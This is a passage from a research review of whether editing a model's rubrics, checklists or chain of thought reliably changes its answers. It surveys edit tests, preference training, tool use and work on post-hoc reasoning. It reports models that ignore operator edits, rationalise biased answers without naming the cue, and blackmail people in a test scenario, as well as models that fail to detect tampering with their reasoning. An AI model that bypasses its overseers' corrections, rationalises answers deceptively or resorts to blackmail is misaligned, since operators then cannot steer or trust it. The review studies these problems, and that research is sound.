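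In other, more direct experiments by Chang and colleagues, removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with the vectors from a different problem changed 2.5%, whereas doing the same with written reasoning changed 95%. The model shifted toward the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, which Chang and colleagues see as a sign that a plan carried over. But chance would give about 50% if the model could only shift toward that answer or away from it. Deliberately pushing an early vector toward an answer changed up to 24.1% of answers. This shows that the vectors can influence the output, but not that they contain steps an operator could identify and edit.

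Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether readable patterns in such vectors occur only in latent reasoning. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small older model, with and without the step that feeds each vector back into the network. Researchers had interpreted one pattern as a search through several possible paths, and another as a scratchpad of intermediate results. Both patterns also appeared in models without the feedback step. Removing the vectors made no difference to one model's accuracy on a path-finding task, but the same type of model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. A pattern that someone can decode is therefore poor evidence of how a model works, and the vectors' influence has to be measured for each task.

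### Why accuracy is not control

The four lines of work make different claims, but each leaves out the experiment that would test control most directly:

| Work | Claim | What the researchers measured | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Planning tokens give "better control" over reasoning | Accuracy, types of error, attention, how easily a classifier separates the clusters | Swap a token and check whether the next step changes to match |
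| Liang and colleagues | Showing a plan first lets users intervene and "improves controllability" | Accuracy and delay, with a language model accepting, rejecting or choosing plans | Have people rewrite a line, and compare the result with a simple retry |
| Zheng and colleagues | A latent vector can steer reasoning as a high-level plan would | Accuracy, speed and changes in internal states | Insert the vector for a different strategy and check whether the solution uses that strategy |
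| Chang and colleagues | Latent reasoning is "interpretably controllable" | Similarity to written reasoning, changed answers, accuracy | Change one intermediate value and check for the answer it implies, with random edits as a comparison |

Higher accuracy is good evidence that a method is useful. A user who only wants correct answers can reasonably prefer a model with SQ-VAE tokens, whatever the tokens mean. But none of these accuracy tests involved a person reading anything, so higher accuracy isn't evidence that people understand the plans.

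The gap between accuracy and control follows from how plans enter the calculation. In the earlier notation, the chance that a model answers question x correctly is

Σₘ p(m | x) p(correct | x, m).

The sum weights each possible plan by how often the model writes it. An operator who intervenes usually puts in a plan m* that the model was unlikely to write. If p(m* | x) is close to zero, the model's response to m* has almost no effect on its measured accuracy. Suppose two models give every student in a class the same rubric marks and the same scores, but one adds up the marks to get the score and the other scores without using them. Their accuracy is identical, but only the first model changes its score when the teacher changes a mark.

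A drop in accuracy when researchers remove a component also doesn't prove that its contents matter. *CALR* (2026) describes a latent-reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when its vectors were removed or replaced with random ones. But accuracy was 0.42 with vectors from a different problem, and 0.43 with the same fixed vectors for every problem. The model needed suitable vectors in those positions, but they didn't have to contain anything about the question. If a written plan worked like this, deleting it would sharply reduce accuracy, but editing a step wouldn't change the answer.

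The best defense of these papers is that most were meant to produce more accurate models, and accuracy is the right measure for that. It is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. It also matters to operators, since few people would use a controllable model that was often wrong. Wang and colleagues included a comparison that separates the effect of informative tokens from that of extra tokens, and Liang and colleagues make clear that their user was simulated. A researcher who uses "control" to mean keeping a long solution on track hasn't claimed that a person can redirect it.

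This defense works well for the accuracy results, and for PILOT, which doesn't offer people a plan to read. It works less well for claims that users can intervene or that reasoning is controllable, because those claims are about what happens after someone changes the plan. Wang and colleagues released their code, so a researcher could test such a claim by swapping one operator token for another, without recruiting participants or developing a new training method.

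## Editing a checklist or rubric and seeing whether the answer follows

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov and colleagues ran the edit tests that the accuracy papers left out. Their plans were the structures a model fills in during schema-guided reasoning, such as rubrics and checklists. They tested twelve open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters.

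They found that models' answers often matched the models' own plans but failed to follow the same plans after an edit. They conclude that the plans influence the answer but don't reliably determine it. That seems right overall, but the results differ a lot between tasks, and some of the failures have causes other than the model bypassing the plan.

### Tasks where each edit has one right result

To score an edit test, researchers need to know which answer the edited plan implies. With most prose plans, that is a matter of opinion. Somov and colleagues chose four tasks in which a fixed rule, C, turns a finished plan m into an answer C(m):

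- **Grading (RiceChem).** The model marks each item of a rubric true or false for a student's chemistry answer and then writes a grade. The grade is the number of items marked true, so every item is worth one point.
- **Fact-checking (AVeriTeC).** The model receives a claim and some questions about it, each with an explanation of the evidence. It marks each question true or false and then writes "Supported" or "Refuted".
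- **Table claims (TabFact).** The model writes a query to check a claim against a table, and then writes the result it expects. For the claim that France won exactly two medals, the query could be `eq{count{filter_eq{all_rows; country; France}}; 2}=True`.
- **Code traces (CRUXEval).** The model lists the values of the variables at each line of a short Python function and then writes what the function returns.

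The model first writes its own plan and answer. If the plan matches the correct one in the dataset, Somov and colleagues introduce an error (a counterfactual edit). If the plan is wrong, they replace it with the correct one (a correction).

In examples published by Somov and colleagues, Qwen-3 8B graded two students' answers to the question about silicon's electrons. For the first student, it correctly marked seven of the eight rubric items true and gave a score of 7. When the researchers changed one of those seven marks to false, the model gave a 6. The second student deserved only two points, but the model gave a 6. When it received the correct rubric, it gave a 2.

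The edited plan forms the start of the model's reply and ends with words such as "Final grade (0-8):", so the model writes only the answer. The question and the student's answer stay in the text, so the model can still use them and bypass the plan. The software always picks the most likely token, so a change in the model's answer can't come from random sampling.

### How the scores work

For case i, call the model's own plan mᵢ and its first answer yᵢ. Call the edited plan mᵢ* and the answer after the edit yᵢ*. The first score, F_ID, measures self-consistency:

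F_ID = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = C(mᵢ)].

Here N is the number of cases, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. The second score, F_Strong, also requires the new answer to match the edited plan:

F_Strong = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = C(mᵢ) and yᵢ* = C(mᵢ*)].

Suppose a model grades ten students and the results are as follows:

| The model's answers match | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both its own rubric and the edited one | 5 |
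| Only its own rubric | 4 |
| Only the edited rubric | 1 |

Nine answers match the original rubric, so F_ID is 0.9. Five cases pass both checks, so F_Strong is 0.5, and the gap between the two scores is 0.4. A teacher who saw only the unedited grades would think the model nearly always used the rubric.

Somov and colleagues also report F_OOD, the share of answers that match the edited plan, whether or not the earlier answer matched the original plan. Here it is 0.6. Of the three measures, F_OOD is the closest to control, because an operator mostly cares whether the edit works. However, a model that gave every student a 6 would sometimes match an edited rubric by luck. F_Strong partly guards against this by requiring a match both before and after the edit.

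That protection also means F_Strong can count a successful correction as a failure. In the second silicon example, Somov and colleagues say the model's own rubric supports a 6, but only four items are marked true, so their rule gives 4. The first answer therefore fails the self-consistency check, and the case counts as a failure even though the correction worked perfectly and would have satisfied a teacher.

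F_Strong also can't be higher than F_ID, since it adds a condition, so the gap between them can't be negative. Somov and colleagues stress that the gap is positive for every model and task, but only its size is informative.

### Results by task and model size

Averaged over all twelve models, answers in the grading task matched the model's own rubric 63% of the time, the edited rubric 58%, and both 46%. For fact-checking, the averages were 70%, 55% and 46%.

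These are the results for four sizes of Qwen 3. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that matched the model's own plan, the edited plan and both:

| Model | Grading | Fact-checking | Table claims | Code traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 44 / 26 / 17 | 77 / 73 / 60 | 11 / 35 / 8 | 26 / 26 / 13 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 92 / 74 / 68 | 84 / 78 / 65 | 29 / 59 / 21 | 48 / 22 / 16 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 63 / 71 / 52 | 72 / 41 / 31 | 28 / 49 / 19 | 55 / 35 / 30 |
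| Qwen-3 235B | 83 / 83 / 70 | 45 / 12 / 10 | 66 / 77 / 56 | 74 / 16 / 15 |

When grading, larger models followed the edited rubric more often. The four smallest models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, followed it in 21% to 40% of cases, compared with 77% to 86% for the four largest, with 14 billion or more. A teacher using one of the largest models would usually get the intended grade, but one edit in five or six would still fail, which is a lot if nobody checks the sum.

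The largest Qwen model was among the worst at following edits to code traces, so a larger model is not always easier to control. Its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time and the edited trace 16% of the time. The 1.7B model's answer matched the edited trace 26% of the time, although that model was far worse at predicting what the code would return.

The fact-checking results need more caution because Somov and colleagues have reported two sets of figures that differ widely. For example, Falcon-3 7B has an F_Strong of 0.46 in an eight-model comparison and 0.76 in the twelve-model one. Both sets have large gaps for some models, but I would not rely on any single figure.

 

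The 235B model's 12% score on edited checklists probably has little to do with control. Its verdicts were right only 40% of the time before any edit, and that accuracy fell to 4% and then 0% with stronger instructions. Guessing between two verdicts would do much better. Somov and colleagues extract answers by simple pattern matching, so the most likely explanation is that the model wrote many verdicts in a form the software didn't recognize.

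Table claims have a similar problem. Guessing "true" or "false" would match a query's result about half the time, but the smaller Qwen models matched their own queries in only 11% to 29% of cases. Many of those queries probably had errors and couldn't run. When the researchers supplied the query, matches rose to between 35% and 59%, still about what guessing would achieve. Only the 235B model, at 77%, clearly did better than guessing.

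### Bypass or poor arithmetic

A model can fail an edit test just because it adds badly. Suppose it reads every rubric faithfully but gets the sum wrong 15% of the time, on both original and edited marks. F_ID and F_OOD would both be 0.85. If the errors were independent, F_Strong would be 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. That is 0.13 lower than the other two scores, even though the model never bypasses the rubric.

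In the grading task, Qwen-3 32B matched its own rubrics 85% of the time, the edited ones 86% of the time and both 75% of the time. Qwen-3 8B, Qwen-3 235B and Llama-3.1 70B also followed edited rubrics at least as often as their own. These results give little reason to think that editing a rubric makes these four models less likely to follow it when grading.

The set-up also makes the arithmetic harder than necessary. The model has to write the grade immediately after the rubric, without first counting the marks in writing, and Somov and colleagues turned off Qwen 3's reasoning mode. A model that could write "items 1, 5 and 6 are true, so the grade is 3" might make fewer mistakes.

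Poor arithmetic is a weaker explanation for the code-trace results. Doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4, yet the 235B model's match rate fell from 74% to 16%. The model has the code as well as the trace, and it predicted the right output for 71% of the original problems, more than any other model. It could often have worked out the answer from the code instead of the edited trace.

The scores can't confirm this because they count all wrong answers alike. After y = 4 becomes y = 7, an answer of 8 suggests that the model used the code, while 15 suggests that it used the trace and miscalculated. The share of failures in which the model repeated its old answer would help distinguish these two kinds of error.

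For prose reasoning, Jia and Mu (2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) similarly distinguish models that silently ignore a planted error from those that correct it openly or follow it. Gemma 2 9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school math but 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. This fits the code result, since a model needs the written steps less when the task is easy for it.

Fact-checking may have another source of error. The published instructions require the model to base its verdict on the checklist, but they include no rule for combining the marks. For example, they don't specify whether a claim is supported if three out of four questions are marked true. The model has to infer the rule from a few worked examples in the prompt, so it could read every mark correctly and still apply the wrong rule.

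### When ignoring an edit makes sense

A counterfactual edit always makes a correct plan wrong. In the code example, a careful programmer who saw y = 7 in the edited trace would object that 3 + 1 is 4. If the model answers 8, it fails the edit test but answers the original question correctly.

If models were ignoring edits for this reason, they should resist errors and accept corrections. Somov and colleagues more often found that models followed errors more readily than corrections. This pattern was clearest in grading, while results were closer to balanced in fact-checking and mixed for table claims. The Falcon models showed it on all three tasks. The comparison leaves out code traces. Sensible resistance therefore can't explain the overall pattern, although it could still explain individual cases.

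Comparing counterfactual edits with corrections isn't entirely fair, though, because corrections apply only where the model's own plan was wrong, so they tend to involve harder cases. A model that misread a student's answer while filling in the rubric could easily misread it the same way when writing the grade. Corrections can also change more of the plan. In the silicon examples, the counterfactual edit changed one mark and the correction changed two. A better test would make both kinds of edit to the same students' rubrics and change the same number of marks with each.

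The asymmetry matters to operators whatever its cause, because people normally edit a plan to correct it. *Breaking the Chain* suggests that testing a model with deliberate errors could overstate how well it will respond to corrections.

### Stronger instructions

An ordinary prompt doesn't mention that someone may have edited the plan, so a model might reasonably treat a conflict between the rubric and the student's answer as a mistake in the rubric. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two stronger prompts. The first states that the plan may have changed and instructs the model to prioritize it in a conflict. The second calls the plan "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and instructs the model to follow it even against common sense.

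The average effect was small. Across the twelve models, F_Strong in grading rose from 0.46 to 0.48 with either prompt. In fact-checking, it rose from 0.46 to 0.49 with the first prompt and to 0.51 with the second.

These averages hide large changes in both directions. With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 235B improved from 0.70 to 0.86 in grading, while Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.27 to 0.17. In fact-checking, Qwen-3 32B improved from 0.50 to 0.76, and the 14B and 70B models gained at least 0.16. Those three models may well have been overriding edits they treated as mistakes. But the 235B model's score on code traces barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.14, even with an instruction to trust the trace over everything else.

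An operator can't count on a firmer instruction to work, but it is easy to try. Testing it on a few dozen edits first would show whether it helps with a particular model and task.

### Preference training

Somov and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B, with direct preference optimization. This method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. In an edit test, a natural pair would be the grade that the edited rubric implies and a grade that it doesn't. The training minimizes the average of

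−log σ(β[log(π(y₊ | x) / π(y₋ | x)) − log(π₀(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))]).

Here x is the whole prompt, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the other answer. π is the probability the trained model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the trained model may move from the original. The loss falls as the trained model favors y₊ over y₋ more strongly than the original did.

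In grading, Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.73, averaged over three training runs. Llama-3.1 8B's rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Qwen's gains were smaller on table claims (0.19 to 0.26) and code traces (0.30 to 0.37).

On fact-checking, Qwen's F_Strong was 0.29 after training, about where it started. The trained model nevertheless got 92% of the verdicts right, so someone who looked only at accuracy would not suspect that it usually failed to follow an edited checklist.

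Somov and colleagues say that preference training substantially improves how well models follow edits, but their results show a substantial improvement for only one model on one task, and modest gains elsewhere.

### Passing the plan to a tool

Letting software apply the rule was the most effective remedy. The model fills in the rubric and then calls a scoring tool, for example `calculate_score` with the list [True, False, True]. The tool counts the true marks, and Somov and colleagues treat its result as the model's answer.

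Across eight models and three tasks, this left most gaps below 0.03. In fact-checking, the gap fell from as high as 0.64 to 0.03 or less for every model. The exceptions were small models in the grading task. Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26, and Falcon-3 3B's gap fell only from 0.19 to 0.18. These models had trouble writing a correct request.

The tool works because the model only has to copy the marks, which appear in the text just before the request, and no longer has to add them up or choose a grade.

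Somov and colleagues infer that most failures without the tool came from difficulty applying the rule, not from bypass. This doesn't follow, because the tool would help both a model that had been adding badly and one that had been grading the student's answer directly. They also note that in fact-checking, models seemed to stick with a verdict once they had chosen it, which sounds more like bypass than bad arithmetic. *Answer Engineering* (2026) reports similar behavior in clinical reasoning text, where a model kept returning to its early diagnosis after repeated rewrites.

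Showing the model the edited rubric without the student's answer could separate the explanations. The model could no longer grade the answer directly, but it would still have to do the arithmetic. If it then gave the grade that follows from the edited rubric, but went back to its old grade when the student's answer was restored, poor arithmetic could not explain the old grade.

With the tool, the experiment tests whether the model copies the result rather than whether its own decision depends on the plan. If a rubric has a fixed rule, the software could apply it directly to the edited marks, without using the model for the final step. That is a good design for a grading system, but few prose plans come with such a rule.

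Making the plan decisive can also lower accuracy. These are the averages for all twelve models without any edits, in percent correct:

| Task | Model writes the answer | Tool calculates the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 28 | 29 |
| Fact-checking | 59 | 50 |
| Table claims | 49 | 28 |
| Code traces | 40 | 30 |

A tool can only be as accurate as the plan it receives. A model that writes a faulty query but reads the table correctly can still reach the right answer by bypassing the query, and the tool prevents this. Accuracy falls most on table claims, which fits the earlier sign that many of the queries didn't work. An operator who repaired the queries could recover some of this accuracy, but one who approved them without checking would be worse off than with no tool.

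Asking for a plan can itself lower accuracy. Somov and colleagues also tested eleven models without a checklist. Those models averaged 82% accuracy in fact-checking without it and 61% with it.

All of these results come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, with the reasoning mode off where there was one. The experiment requires putting words into the model's reply, which most closed models don't allow. Much stronger models now exist. The grading results suggest they would follow a simple rubric more reliably, but the code results suggest they might also be more likely to work out the answer themselves.

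### Other edit tests on structured plans

Later studies have made related edits on other tasks. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the rubric itself, not the marks on it. They had Qwen2.5-7B judge whether answers to health questions met clinicians' criteria. They then had another model reverse the meaning of each criterion, so an answer that had passed should now fail. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answers, and in 32.2% when Llama had.

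A second experiment makes this seemingly strong evidence of bypass harder to interpret. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and replaced an answer that met it with one that didn't. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. If it had been ignoring the criterion and judging the answer directly, it should have given the expected pair more often. A separate classifier could also predict the judge's verdicts better than chance from the text of the criterion alone, so some wordings may make the judge more likely to say yes. A language model wrote the reversed criteria and answers, and errors in them could also account for part of the result.

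In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the final image classifier can't bypass the written caption because it never sees the picture. For the 20 most often misclassified classes in each dataset, the researchers added one typical feature of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points. For flowers it rose from 60.6% to 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the pictures were still misclassified. Without access to the picture, the classifier responded usefully to the edits, but it still didn't interpret every edited caption correctly.

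In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested corrections in a setting closer to a doctor's work. They trained a model to list a few findings about a skin lesion, such as the type of pigment pattern, and then diagnose melanoma or rule it out. In 73 of the 395 test cases, the model got both the diagnosis and at least one finding wrong. They replaced the wrong findings in these cases with the correct ones from the dataset, about 2.3 per case, and asked for a new diagnosis. Accuracy over the whole test set rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, or about 20 more correct diagnoses, so the corrections fixed roughly 27% of the 73 cases.

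A model can take every correction into account and still be bad at working out what the findings mean together, so the other 73% are not necessarily cases of bypass. Yang and colleagues also corrected a concept bottleneck model, which has no direct route from the picture to the diagnosis. The corrections repaired only about 16 of 82 cases, or 20%, even though they changed nearly three times as many findings per case.

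A repaired diagnosis also doesn't prove that the content of the correction changed the model's answer. The test allowed only two diagnoses and included only cases the model had got wrong, so any change of answer counted as a repair. Changing an equal number of irrelevant findings in the same 73 cases would show how many diagnoses change just because the text is different. Correcting findings in cases where the diagnosis was already right would also help, since a doctor who edits the list won't know beforehand which diagnoses are wrong.

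## Editing free-form reasoning text

It's often unclear how an edit to free-form reasoning text, such as deleting one sentence from a page, should change the answer. With a rubric, anyone can work out what an edit should do, because a rule turns the marks into a grade. The model also usually writes more reasoning before it answers, so it can undo the edit.

In a few standard tests, researchers let a model write its reasoning, then cut the text off partway, insert a mistake, replace the whole text or add an instruction. They put the changed text back into the model's reply as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there.

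Several of these tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In one example, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population has at least four. After the researchers' software changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options. It chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%. The edit clearly affected the answer, but in a way an operator could hardly have predicted. Among the eight sets of questions tested, reasoning changed the answer over 60% of the time on algebra problems and under 10% of the time on easy science questions. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning.

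Turpin and colleagues (2023) changed the question instead of the reasoning, and showed that a cue in the prompt can push a model toward an answer, which it then justifies without mentioning the cue. To examine how such cues work, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, collected 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of each to a prompt without the suggestion. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The reasoning text itself therefore carried the bias, spread over many sentences, so correcting just one of them would probably have little effect.

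### Adding an instruction to the reasoning

Some edits to reasoning do steer models as intended. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes software that monitors the reasoning as the model generates it and adds a sentence when a chosen word or marker appears. In most of the experiments, the sentence came at the start of the reasoning. When the request was for an itinerary without commas, the added sentence was "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

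On about 500 prompts with checkable instructions like this, the added sentence raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points across four models. R1-Qwen-32B gained the most, but its accuracy was only 1.9 points higher than with a prompt that repeated the instruction as a reminder.

The comparison with a reminder is important because rewriting a prompt is easier than editing reasoning. A second task makes the same comparison. The model had to carry out a main instruction and ignore another one hidden in the accompanying data. These are the percentages of hidden instructions it ignored:

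| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reminder in prompt | Sentence in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |

For QwQ-32B, the reminder worked better than the sentence in the reasoning. Using both worked best for every model, so editing the reasoning does help, but much of the gain over an ordinary prompt was possible without it.

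The largest effect was on harmful requests. The R1 models refused fewer than 20% of them by default. Starting the reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised refusals by about 40 percentage points, while the two larger models answered almost as many harmless questions as before. The same sentence had less effect when it was placed in the middle of the reasoning or near the end.

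In the first two tasks, the added sentence supports something the prompt already requires. The safety sentence is better evidence of control because it conflicts with the user's request. But it sets a general approach, and a model that follows it might still not use a changed step in a calculation.

### Answers formed before the reasoning

A model may have an answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for these early answers in five small models without special reasoning training. Each question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible, had two possible answers.

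They recorded the network's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before the reasoning began. They then calculated

w = μ(yes) − μ(no),

where μ(yes) is the average state before questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and μ(no) is the average for "no". For a new question, a state that points more in the direction of w predicts a "yes". They scored these predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question ranks above a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

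The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks but 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning also improved accuracy most. This suggests that the models worked out more of the answer in the text when they needed to.

Next, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the internal state while the model wrote its reply. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding random directions of the same size did. Some models then generated false claims that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others reasoned correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then called that statement implausible.

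However, the researchers kept adding w while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the choice of "yes" or "no" directly, as well as any earlier commitment. They acknowledge that stopping just before the final answer would help separate these effects.

An early answer also doesn't mean that the model will ignore edited reasoning. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task, and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or introduced a small error that implied the opposite answer. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were:

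| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.00 | 6% | 78% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.78 | 10% | 36% |
| Judging social behavior | 1.00 | 0% | 14% |
| Sports sentences | 0.96 | 10% | 42% |

On anachronisms, the model's answer was almost perfectly predictable in advance and rarely needed the reasoning, but wrong reasoning still changed it in most cases. Deleting the reasoning therefore tests whether the model needs it. Operators mostly care whether the model will follow different reasoning, which they can test by replacing the text.

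GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, gave different results. Its answers were harder to predict in advance except on anachronisms, and adding w had almost no effect on any task. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text, though one model is weak evidence for that.

### Changing the conclusion

If reasoning models do depend more on their text, we might expect them to follow an edited conclusion. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested this on six reasoning models in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. A thinking draft is the reasoning a model writes before a separate, visible answer.

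Researchers added a new conclusion to the end of each reasoning draft. It was either a bare statement that another option was correct or a plausible justification for that option written by GPT-4o-mini. In one example, a question about Tunisia had the options 24%, 39%, 54% and 69%, and the edited draft ended by choosing 39%. QwQ-32B chose 39% when it had to answer immediately, but 24% when it could explain itself first.

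Averaged over both kinds of conclusion and both ways of answering, the models' answers matched the edited conclusion in 20% to 46% of cases on hard science questions and 13% to 82% on simpler factual questions. Agreement usually increased when the models answered immediately, without a visible explanation. For the smallest model, agreement with bare conclusions on the science questions rose from 23% to 77%. The visible explanation is evidently another round of reasoning, so if an operator edits only the draft, the model can still reach a different answer while writing the explanation.

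Reinforcement learning seems to make the problem worse. Skywork-OR1 is R1-32B trained further with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. R1-32B's answers matched the edited conclusion 41% of the time on the science questions and 82% on the factual ones, while Skywork-OR1's matched it 30% and 50% of the time.

These figures are weaker evidence of bypass than they appear. The edit changes the end of the draft but leaves all the earlier reasoning, which often supports the original answer. A model that used every sentence could reasonably give more weight to several pages of argument than to one unsupported line. Consistent with this, the larger models usually followed a conclusion more often when it came with a justification.

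In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) avoided this problem by placing the edit at the start of a model's reasoning. They had OpenAI's o3 write flawed arguments for wrong answers to 7,186 questions in seven fields, and the model being tested continued from each argument. They included only cases where the argument contradicted the tested model's own earlier reasoning.

The test has three conditions. The model's original response must be consistent from reasoning to answer and must explain any change of position. The response after the edit must meet the same standard. The edit must also change the position of either the new reasoning or the final answer. Across twelve open reasoning models, 49.7% of cases failed at least one condition.

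Most failures came from the second condition. For example, a model might continue from the flawed argument and then give its original answer without explaining the flaw. Pass rates were lowest for coding (24%) and math (28%), and highest for legal questions (70%). An error in code or arithmetic leads to a result the model can check, while many legal questions have reasonable arguments on both sides.

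Model size was a poor predictor of the pass rate. Qwen3-32B passed 73% of the time, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B passed only 28%. Training mattered more than size. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. But a version of MiMo trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 59%, about the same as the base model, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lower the pass rate.

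### Correcting errors and resisting edits

Suppose an operator inserts a false step, and the model writes "Wait, that's wrong" and returns to its original answer. As with the edited code traces, the model answers the question correctly but the edit fails. Researchers disagree about how to score it:

| What the model does with an inserted error | Xiong and colleagues | Han and colleagues | von Recum and colleagues | Does the edit give control? |
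|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it to the answer it implies | Faithful | Faithful | Failure | Yes |
| Points it out and keeps the original answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Success | No |
| Keeps the original answer without comment | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Success | No |

(The entries for Han and colleagues follow from their formula, which requires the reasoning or the answer to change.)

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) treat recovery from edits as the goal in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (fourth column). They interrupted correct reasoning from nine open models at five points with wrong steps, false facts, random characters, passages from Wikipedia and other changes. They then had each model finish its own reasoning eight times. In most settings, nearly every problem still had at least five correct answers out of eight. The strongest models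 stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

Recovering from a wrong step took extra computation. Eight of the nine models generated 9% to 32% more reasoning than before, and the ninth generated nearly five times as much. The text just after an edit often included expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right."

This recovery rate probably overstates how well models resist errors in general, because the test used only problems that all the models had already solved. A model has the least need for any particular step on such problems. An operator is more likely to intervene when the model is struggling, and the model might then be worse at telling a bad edit from a good one.

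The experiment also can't show whether models accept corrections. One kind of edit inserted a correct step, but into reasoning that was already leading to the right answer. In a published example, the model checked the step, confirmed it and continued. Testing corrections requires starting from wrong reasoning, repairing one step and seeing whether the answer improves more than it would if the model tried again.

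Even an edit that preserves the meaning can lower accuracy. When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, including the deliberate errors. The paraphrases had removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt 7.6% of the time in their later sentences, about half the normal rate. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made little difference, but their model wrote only about four sentences per question. With modern reasoning models, an operator who tidies the text could make the answer worse.

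### Unfamiliar sentences and repeated steps

An inserted sentence can also fail to steer a model because the model would never have written it at that point. Macar and colleagues studied this in a scenario where models sometimes blackmail or threaten to expose someone. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. The sentences were written by hand, generated by another model, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context. All three kinds had little effect on the outcome.

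The researchers then had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those that expressed the same kind of concern. These sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Yet handwritten sentences had changed the plan in the text immediately around them almost as often, in 65% of blackmail cases compared with 67% for the model's own sentences. Models often seem to have responded briefly to a handwritten sentence and then returned to their original plan.

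Sentences written for that exact point may be more persuasive because they are more specific to the situation, as well as because their style is familiar. Giving the handwritten sentences the same details would help separate the two explanations.

An operator could ask for twenty continuations and choose the best one, but this works only if the model sometimes writes what the operator wants. The edits that add the most information are often the ones the model was least likely to write. The agent in the calendar example would never have written that three other programs depended on the code, because nobody had given it that information.

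Deleting a step has a related problem, which is that the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling the text until a sentence's meaning no longer appeared anywhere later in the reasoning. They measured the sentence's importance as

D[p(A | meaning absent) ‖ p(A | sentence present)],

where A is the outcome and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect once they were gone. Deleting a plan sentence only once could therefore make it look unimportant, just because the model wrote the same plan again two sentences later.

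If models recognized edits as tampering, they might also behave differently during a test. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four recent open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They edited half of the chains of thought, warned the models that this might have happened and asked whether it had. Accuracy was usually only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not reliably above it. On two of the three sets of questions, most models failed to notice even when the second half of their reasoning was missing. Without a warning, they did no better than chance.

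The models spotted irrelevant insertions more easily than other edits. On one set of questions, they found the inserted step in 43% to 90% of cases when told that someone had added one. They located deletions and paraphrases only a few percent of the time. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, so they were probably noticing oddities in the text rather than recognizing their own style.

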